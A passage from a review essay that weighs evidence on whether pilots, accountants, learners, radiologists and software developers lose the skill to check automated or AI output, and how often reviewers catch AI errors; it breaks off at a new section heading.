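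Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Each pilot followed a radio beam down to the runway by hand, using basic instruments. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the beam than the short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of precision than time since flight school, total flying hours or hours on that type of aircraft.

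This is good evidence that past experience does not preserve a skill indefinitely, but weaker evidence about automation. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they would get less practice at landing even in an aircraft with no autopilot. People who review AI output are in a different situation, because a radiologist with a fast tool may handle more cases than before.

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots' handling of the controls had held up well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) draws on this experiment and examines whether the same split between physical and mental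 skills appears in pilots who keep flying but leave much of the work to automation.

Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a full simulator of their aircraft. Each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (an aborted landing) with different parts of the automation switched off. A copilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

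The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but when the pilots flew the arrival that way, they left the assigned course on just one of 48 occasions. They missed assigned speeds more often than with the autopilot on (15% of the time against 8%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

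Navigation went much worse. Without the flight computer, pilots had to track their own position, consult the chart and reset the equipment at each stage, tasks that none of them practised on the job. Nearly all could tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon, so they had not forgotten how to operate it. But seven of the 16 were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon the landing. Six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors that the researchers recorded.

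The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots never compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The pilots could tell that something was wrong, but many struggled to work out what it was or to stop relying on the bad reading. A reviewer who feels uneasy about an AI's output also needs to work out what is wrong and stop relying on that output.

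Pilots whose airline training sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

They also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time when the flight computer was available, compared with 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers think some pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and their skill had declined as a result. That may be right, but with 16 people it is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that distracted pilots make more mistakes at the time, in which case part of the problem would be poor attention rather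 than lost skill.

The results for manual control conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted deviations large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how precisely a much larger group of pilots followed the beam. Pilots can lose some precision and still fly safely, and Casner and colleagues also describe some "rustiness".

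All of these studies of working airline pilots are cross-sectional. They compared pilots at one point in time, so they cannot show that any pilot got worse. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in ways other than practice, and pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, which would produce Ebbatson's result without any decline. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well their pilots had navigated before flight computers took over, only the pilots' own word that their early training had been thorough. The 1971 experiment did test the same people twice, but it measured the effect of complete inactivity. Together, the studies make a loss of skill likely, especially in navigation, but do not establish how quickly it happens.

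### An accounting firm that gave up its software

Unlike the pilot studies, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study of an accounting firm covers the period from the introduction of automation until after its removal. The firm, in Northern Europe, had nearly 1,000 employees and kept accounts for other companies. One of its tasks was to manage fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars, whose cost a company writes off over several years. In the firm's country, the figures for the accounts and for tax often differ, and accountants have to track the difference from year to year. If they don't, the error builds up and becomes hard to trace.

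The accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought specialised software. An accountant then entered the price of each asset and chose a method for writing it off. The software did the calculations, showed the logic behind them to anyone who wanted to follow it, and produced the reports, including one laid out like the official tax form. The vendor updated the software when the law changed.

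The managers did think about skill, and appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside courses and taught colleagues what had changed. The firm encouraged the other accountants to attend such courses but did not require it, and never tested their knowledge. The software worked so well that neither seemed necessary. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

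The accountants rarely opened the explanations. One of them, Amy, often stopped listening during internal training because the software already contained the rules. Another, Mary, answered questions from the tax office by copying the software's suggested replies. They sent off reports without examining them, although they were responsible for checking them. Amy and Mary had joined around when the software arrived and had never learned the finer points as well as Sue had. So the firm's problem was partly deskilling and partly never-skilling. The staff later complained that their skills "had eroded", which tends to obscure this difference.

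In 2015 senior managers replaced the firm's separate systems with a single one to simplify its IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards, and the firm lost much of its remaining expertise.

Some months later, the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the old software had always done it and, as Amy put it, "we kind of didn't even know". The firm had to call in consultants from the software's vendor to trace the missing amounts. The accountants asked for the automation back, but the managers thought accountants should know how to do this work themselves.

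Relearning took a long time. The accountants studied old client files and reconstructed the software's calculations in spreadsheets. They read up on tax law, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. This time the managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with four causal loops, chains of effects that lead back to where they began:

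- **Mindfulness loop.** A burdensome task makes accountants work attentively. Over time this builds skill, and the task becomes easier.
- **Reliance loop.** The same burden makes accountants rely on the software, which lightens the work at once.
- **Individual skill-erosion loop.** Relying on the software makes accountants complacent, so they work less attentively and lose skill. The task then becomes harder for them to do or understand, and they rely on the software even more.
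- **Organisational skill-erosion loop.** The software improves the firm's results, which makes managers complacent too. They stop insisting on training, and the accountants' attention and skill decline further.

People tend to rely on the software rather than learn from it because relying on it brings immediate relief, while the benefits of learning come only later. The software's explanations could have supported learning, but the researchers argue that they also encouraged reliance, because people felt they could look up the reasoning whenever they needed it.

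The firm became dependent on its software. This is a serious problem, but it differs from managers removing accountants because they have become poor checkers, which is not a step in any of the four loops. When the firm's managers discovered the loss of skill, they introduced compulsory training. The recovery also counts against the strongest claims that such losses are irreversible, although the firm still had its accountants and could hire the vendor's experts.

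This evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm, and the first interviews took place after the software had gone. Nobody tested the accountants' skills. People who have just been through an embarrassing failure may exaggerate how much they once knew or how little attention they had been paying. The missing entries are harder to attribute to exaggeration, since the tax agency and clients noticed them. But they were errors in the accountants' own work under the new system. The old software seems to have made hardly any mistakes, so its seven years of use provide little evidence about whether the accountants would have caught one.

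### What carries over to people who review AI

Reviewing an AI's output is more like navigating an aircraft than holding it steady. A person who supervises an AI agent has to keep track of what it has done, know what should come next and recognise when a plausible result is wrong. Skills of this kind declined most in both the 1971 experiment and the study of 747 pilots.

Reviewers, however, see cases every day. A radiologist who corrects a tool's draft reports still looks at scans, unlike someone who learned to insert a breathing tube and then went a year without doing it. If even occasional practice slows the loss as much as Tatel's figures suggest, the rates from studies of disuse should overstate how quickly she loses her skill.

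How much they overstate it probably depends on what the radiologist does with each scan. The 747 pilots were present on every flight and the accountants handled every report, but that did not keep them competent. Standard procedure required the pilots to back up the computer's calculations with rough ones of their own, which would have given them practice, but a pilot can also leave the calculations to the computer. Likewise, a radiologist who only confirms the tool's marks may see more scans than ever but get very little practice.

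Nobody yet knows how many months or years it takes skilled workers to lose these abilities. Measuring this would require repeated unaided tests of the same reviewers and a record of how much of the work they still did themselves. The Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies ran for years, but they tracked few doctors closely and did not record how hard each one searched while the AI was on. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, conclude that the evidence from medicine and aviation does not establish whether a change in practice itself alters people's later ability to find errors independently, or how long it takes to restore that ability. They propose a study that would link work records to repeated performance tests.

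## Do people who learn with AI acquire the skill to check it?

Never-skilling could matter more than deskilling in the long run, because people usually relearn an old skill faster than they first acquired it. The pilots who struggled without their flight computers had once known how to navigate, but a trainee who has always had an AI's help may have nothing to relearn. As with Bainbridge's plant operators, a profession can lose its ability to review once the people who learned the work by hand retire, even if no individual gets worse. The loss would also be hard to detect, because a trainee has no earlier, better score to compare with her current one.

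Some medical educators also worry about what they call mis-skilling, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) defines as acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning. The paper cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. This could be ordinary automation bias, and it does not show that the students kept making the same mistakes afterwards.

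### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a reviewer's situation. The 52 participants wrote code in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

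The quiz covered finding errors in code, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio, all of which a person needs to supervise AI-written code. The AI group did clearly worse. *AI assistance coding skills*, a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper itself gives a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, which is about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group also did not finish significantly faster.

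The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. Participants ran into a median of three errors without AI and one with it, and some of those errors could only be fixed by someone who understood how Trio works. This explanation is plausible and worrying for review, but the researchers had not planned the breakdown by question type. A quiz question about a bug also usually reveals that there is a bug, which a reviewer would not know beforehand.

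From screen recordings, the researchers sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
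| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI check or fix the code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the two people in the highest-scoring group worked almost exactly like the four who had the AI write everything, except that they then asked about the code. A manager who saw only the finished programs could not have told the two groups apart. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than time spent on it.

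### When the help disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 354 Americans recruited online worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The assistant was then removed without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the others solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them (20% against 11%).

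That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the AI group could reach this threshold by copying the AI's answers. In all, the exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. To address this, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people and based exclusions on a short unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, 201 people answered reading-comprehension questions. After the AI was removed, the AI group answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for the others.

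In all three experiments, the difference in skipped problems was about half the difference in correct answers, so part of the effect may come from people giving up rather than not knowing how to continue. Participants' pay in the fraction experiments did not depend on getting answers right, so a reviewer who is responsible for the result has more reason to persist than they did.

In the repeat experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This fits the programming results. However, the 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, far more than the group that never had it. Both groups had practised on the same problems without help, so the people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with.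 The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the start, although scores on the short initial test did not differ significantly.

A study of logic puzzles has the same problem. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people arrange six objects in order according to five rules. Everyone worked alone in the first and last phases. In the 20-minute phase between them, two of the three groups could use points to buy hints from a simulated AI, which always gave the correct position of one object. In the last phase, people who had bought hints placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But people chose whether to buy hints, and 33 of the 82 who could never did, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of the hints.

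Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer but gives a weaker result. Between the first and last phases, the rate rose by 1.95 objects a minute in the group without hints, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap ones. The difference between the no-hint and cheap-hint groups passes only a lenient statistical test (p below 0.10, one-sided). All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-hint group took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without hints. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the number of hints a person bought made no difference.

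On the logic puzzles, people's performance with hints overstated how well they would do alone. An employer who judges trainees by their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate how well they would work without AI.

Bastani and colleagues found a larger effect in Turkish high schools, where they gave some of about 1,000 students unrestricted access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students did 48% better in practice but scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI on a later exam where nobody could use it. Other students used a version with safeguards, including hints designed by teachers, and did not suffer the same loss. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this version prevented harm but did not show a gain over learning without AI.

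### Learners who did better after using AI

An experiment with ordinary ChatGPT suggests the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Graders who did not know which students had used AI also tended to prefer the essays that the AI group wrote without AI in the second session.

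Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain. More students in the AI group admitted to using unauthorised help on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody reported or saw any cheating in the second session a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is more trustworthy. It is also in line with other research. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

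Most of the Middlebury students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, and only seven had it do the work for them throughout. Graders rated those seven students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the essays of students without AI, but the advantage had disappeared a week later.

The programmers and the Middlebury students used the same AI model and had the same time limit, so the researchers' instructions probably explain much of why the results were opposite. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets. The students with AI studied for as long as the others, but spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues,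 in which the harm to exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored as well as they did. Most workplaces are probably closer to the programming experiment, because employers usually buy AI to save time.

AI systems built to teach can help people learn. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent learning gains for the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance test. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who chatted with an AI tutor did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors, though human experts checked every AI message before it was sent and approved 76.4% of them with little or no change. Both trials tested tutors,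 however, and a tool that drafts a radiologist's report has a different job.

Studies of legal work are more relevant to professional training. In a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students first summarised and combined legal materials, some of them using AI. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* says that the AI users did 50% to 70% better at this, and that they still did better in the next stage, when everyone wrote a legal analysis without AI. The researchers suggest that AI gave students a stronger foundation for the later analysis. This counts against the idea that using AI early on leaves people unable to reason about a case, but it shows only that the students had a better grasp of one set of materials, not that they became better lawyers.

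In another trial, which lasted three months, Autor and colleagues randomised access to AI among 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, according to the newsletter The Signal. When both groups then worked without AI, the lawyers who had been using it did better by 0.32 standard deviations. The advantage was larger among senior lawyers (0.45), while juniors who had used AI produced more good work and more poor work than the comparison group. Contractor and Reyes describe the same trial as showing an improvement among seniors but not juniors. According to the trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the tool came with training in how to use it, which may account for some of the gain.

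This trial is better evidence about professionals than any of the one-hour experiments. It gives no sign that AI made the lawyers worse on average. But it suggests that people may need a foundation of expertise, which junior staff still have to build, before they can learn much from working with AI.

### What an hour can show about a career

The programmers practised for about half an hour, and the people solving fractions finished the whole study in about 13 minutes. Experiments this short can show that someone learns less from an exercise if the AI does it for her, but not how much she will know after five years of training. A programmer who missed an idea in Trio might learn it the next day, when her program fails and she has to find out why. Doctors in training also have exams and supervisors who ask them to explain their decisions.

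The losses could also accumulate. Liu and colleagues point out that people need fractions before they can learn algebra, so someone who skips the early steps may find every later one harder. They also suggest that people who get used to instant answers begin to find unaided work more tiring, which gives them another reason to ask the AI. Both ideas are reasonable, but they tested people immediately after removing the AI and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

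Longer studies do not settle the question. The new Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better without it, and the less experienced ones in Norway showed no clear change. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* followed an online mathematics platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release and linked AI to less study time and less knowledge. The study used millions of records of students' work but was not an experiment.

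The tools have also changed. Shen and Tamkin studied a chat assistant, so people had to ask it questions and put its answers into their own code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because an agent can do the whole task with less involvement from the learner.

A more basic limitation is that the experiments with programmers, fractions, puzzles and essays tested only what people could do or explain without AI. None then tested oversight by giving people an AI's work with planted errors and counting how many they caught. The debugging questions came closest, and were also where the programmers who had used AI did worst.

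### Will junior work still produce reviewers?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most developed version of the pipeline argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, where they call it the "Missing Junior Loop". People become experts by doing routine work for years. If companies automate that work, they save money now but stop producing the people who could verify the AI's output later, when there will be more of it to check. The paper is theoretical and does not measure whether this is happening. The argument holds only if AI takes over the tasks that juniors learn from and no other training can make up for the loss.

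Some junior work clearly teaches the people who do it. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* argues that people build lasting understanding through "productive struggle", and the programmers who learned most about debugging had run into more errors. The accounting firm's newer staff had missed such work because the software did it.

Other junior work may teach very little, and handing it to an AI could free up time for more useful work. The Middlebury students learned more despite writing less. The law students let AI do much of the work of combining sources, traditionally a junior lawyer's task, and then reasoned better when working without it. So the number of junior tasks a company automates is a poor measure of how much it harms its future supply of experts. It matters more whether juniors still have to form their own judgements and find out when they are wrong.

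Moving juniors straight into reviewing may not solve the problem. *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (Schwarcz, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers to complex or unfamiliar legal questions well enough to evaluate them, and that junior lawyers struggle most. A firm that has AI write drafts and its newest lawyers check them would be giving those lawyers the work they are least ready for.

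AI might also replace some of the training it removes. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI-generated practice to shorten the time people need to master a skill. Some support comes from a study of 5,172 customer service agents at a company that introduced an AI that suggested replies. The essay *the apprenticeship cliff* reports that agents with the AI and two months' experience performed about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. During software outages, agents who had used the AI kept some of their improvement, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. They had learned to write good replies, but the outages did not test whether they could recognise a bad suggestion.

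Medical trainees are mostly teaching themselves to use AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, while 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. They also describe a second-year resident who handed in a flawless AI-written note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. A supervisor can discover this problem early by asking for that explanation, but not by reading the note alone.

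Competitive programming offers some evidence that unaided tests can identify people who have learned properly. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao compared their records with the entry lists of two major competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results were consistent with the idea that the qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI alongside their own practice and kept out those who used it instead of practising. However, identifying skilled people does not increase their number, and the people in this study were unusually motivated.

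Learning with AI could therefore plausibly leave a profession short of reviewers, especially where juniors hand over whole tasks under time pressure and nobody tests them without the AI, but there is no good evidence yet that this has happened. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that such evidence might come late because data on AI adoption are much better at showing how people use the skills they already have than whether the next generation is acquiring them.

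## How often do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Researchers test review skill by giving people deliberately wrong AI advice, whereas the experiments on learning tested people after taking the AI away. In a typical automation-bias experiment, the researchers collect cases whose correct answers they already know and attach wrong advice to some of them. Participants then judge all the cases without knowing which advice is wrong. If they do worse on the cases with wrong advice than they would have without it, the advice misled them.

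Experiments differ in how they estimate what people would have done without the AI's advice. The cleanest way is to have the same people judge the same cases with and without the AI, several weeks apart. Some experiments instead compare cases where the AI gave wrong advice with cases where it gave right advice. This produces larger differences, because right advice improves the baseline results.

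### Wrong advice in medicine

The best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the tool, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

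Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The five radiologists in the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. They still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Because the three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, a hospital that compared its novices and experts only while the tool was working well would have seen little reason to prefer the experts.

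These figures do not estimate how often radiologists miss errors in practice. Nobody read the 12 mammograms without a suggestion, so some may simply have been hard to read. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient depended on the result, and that tools in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists could catch errors more or less often in practice, because they have reason to be careful with a real patient but less reason to suspect a tool that is almost always right.

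Radiologists can also make mistakes when the AI marks nothing. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an experiment by Adnan Taib of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Without the AI, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that it had missed. With the AI, the median reader found 39% of them. The test was small and contained unusually many AI errors, but it compared the same cases with and without the tool, so the difference is easier to interpret than the one in Dratsch's study.

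*Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the same question, reports that readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second when the AI had missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 times without AI. This drop is small compared with the loss of almost half the detections, but an average over the whole image could hide a larger change around the tumour. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes the same pattern among people who opened information that contradicted a computer's wrong advice about medicines, then accepted the advice anyway.

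Experience made more difference in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without commercial software that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst. The two readings were at least four weeks apart, and the software raised a false alarm on half of the scans. The three novices rated the falsely marked spots as certainly free of an aneurysm 63.3% of the time without the software, but only 23.3% of the time with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the software, compared with 9 times without it. The three most experienced readers rated the spots as certainly free of an aneurysm 63.3% of the time in both readings.

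The software also helped the novices, who found every aneurysm with it and only 69% without it, so they may have been better off overall. Reviewers may also recognise more errors than they correct. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

Training people to use AI critically does not reliably stop them from missing its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the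 recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

Both scores are averages across all six cases, including three in which everyone received sound advice. If the whole difference comes from the other three cases, the physicians given flawed advice scored more than 20 points lower on those. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

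People may be no more gullible toward machines than toward each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If so, a reviewer who follows an AI's bad advice has a weakness that people had long before AI, and she may have it whether or not her own skill has declined.

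People also don't reliably catch the worst errors. *Putting a human in the loop* describes an experiment in which participants could adjust an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest. When they adjusted an estimate, they also made smaller corrections to the largest errors. This should worry an organisation that keeps a reviewer mainly to prevent disasters, though the participants were estimating performance scores and might have noticed a disaster in their own field.

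### Developers who supervise coding agents

Reviewing code usually takes longer than reviewing an image, and agents can write far more code than anyone can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after agents became available.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee AI agents. Most had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the result afterwards and relied on shortcuts. Two of these shortcuts, which Mitchell and colleagues drew from this study, were trusting the agent's plan and trusting code that passed its tests. The developers also skimmed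 summaries and lists of functions for anything odd, and they tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are clearly sensible. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of code for a larger system. Developers also worked hard to prevent errors by restricting what the agent could do, agreeing on a plan with it and giving it small tasks. A detection rate measured at the final review doesn't count the errors prevented this way.

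The developers found agent-written code hard to review because they had not written it. One who wanted to change a font size first spent quite some time working out the code. Developers can lose familiarity with a program in this way even when their general skill is intact. *Hedwig* (2026) reports that, of 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed, 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review.

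*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bugs get through, which interviews and surveys cannot do. In the study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect that broke a less obvious requirement or caused a failure in an unusual case. Participants had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

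Participants seldom suspected that they had missed the defect. After 34 of the 43 tasks in which it survived, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others. They also spent more of that time not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking, so an employer who monitored keystrokes might mistake careful review for inactivity.

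A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after one in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true difference could be much smaller. Participants also fixed more of the hidden defects in the second half of the experiment, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. The share rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain the improvement as well as the feedback does.

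The lowest detection rate comes from a much larger test by Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment, where Anthropic replaced a single permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

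Falling attention would explain the decline, which happened within a session, too quickly for the testers to have lost skill. But more than 80% of them approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The testers were probably careless because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why an automated check would now approve most commands instead of the user. The figure is good evidence that people can approve commands without reading them, but weaker evidence of how often developers do so when their own files are at risk.

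### What experience suggests about lost skill

Automation bias appeared in these experiments as soon as people used the tool. Most of the experiments lasted only a session or two, which is too short for deskilling. Review can therefore be weak even where nobody has lost any skill.

*Looks Fine to Me* includes a rough test of whether working with agents erodes review skill. If it does, people who often used agents should have missed more of the hidden defects. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association in either direction, but with 36 participants they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The frequent users may also have been better programmers to begin with.

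Experience in the task itself did help. Three of the studies divided people by experience or skill, and the most experienced or skilled group did best in each:

| Study | What counts as success | Lowest group | Middle group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct rating despite a wrong suggestion | 19.8% (11 people) | 24.8% (11) | 45.5% (5) |
| Kim and colleagues | Falsely marked spot rated certainly clear | 23.3% (3) | 46.7% (3) | 63.3% (3) |
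| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defect fixed | 16.7% (6) | 39.1% (23) | 57.1% (7) |

This indirectly supports the third link of the loop, the claim that lower unaided skill makes people worse reviewers. The groups are tiny, and Dissanayake's participants rated their own ability, but the same pattern appears in mammograms, brain scans and code, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Still, comparing novices with experts does not show how experts' skills decline. A radiologist who has stopped searching images unaided keeps expertise that a resident lacks. She may be slower to spot a faint abnormality but know very well what kinds of mistake the software makes. Experts also differ from novices in ways unrelated to practice. They may be more willing to contradict a machine, and those who stay in a specialty for 15 years may have been better at it from the start.

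The aneurysm study shows how hard it is to separate skill from confidence. Without the software, novices and experts were certain that exactly the same share of the falsely marked spots were clear, but only the novices changed their minds when the software disagreed. The novices may have lacked the confidence to overrule it. But they also missed many real aneurysms when working alone. They may have called a spot clear because they noticed nothing there, while an expert saw a harmless loop in the artery and recognised it. If so, the experts resisted the false alarm because they were better at reading scans. A study could distinguish between these explanations by following the same reviewers as their practice declined and testing them both with and without the AI.

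### Why rare errors are harder to catch

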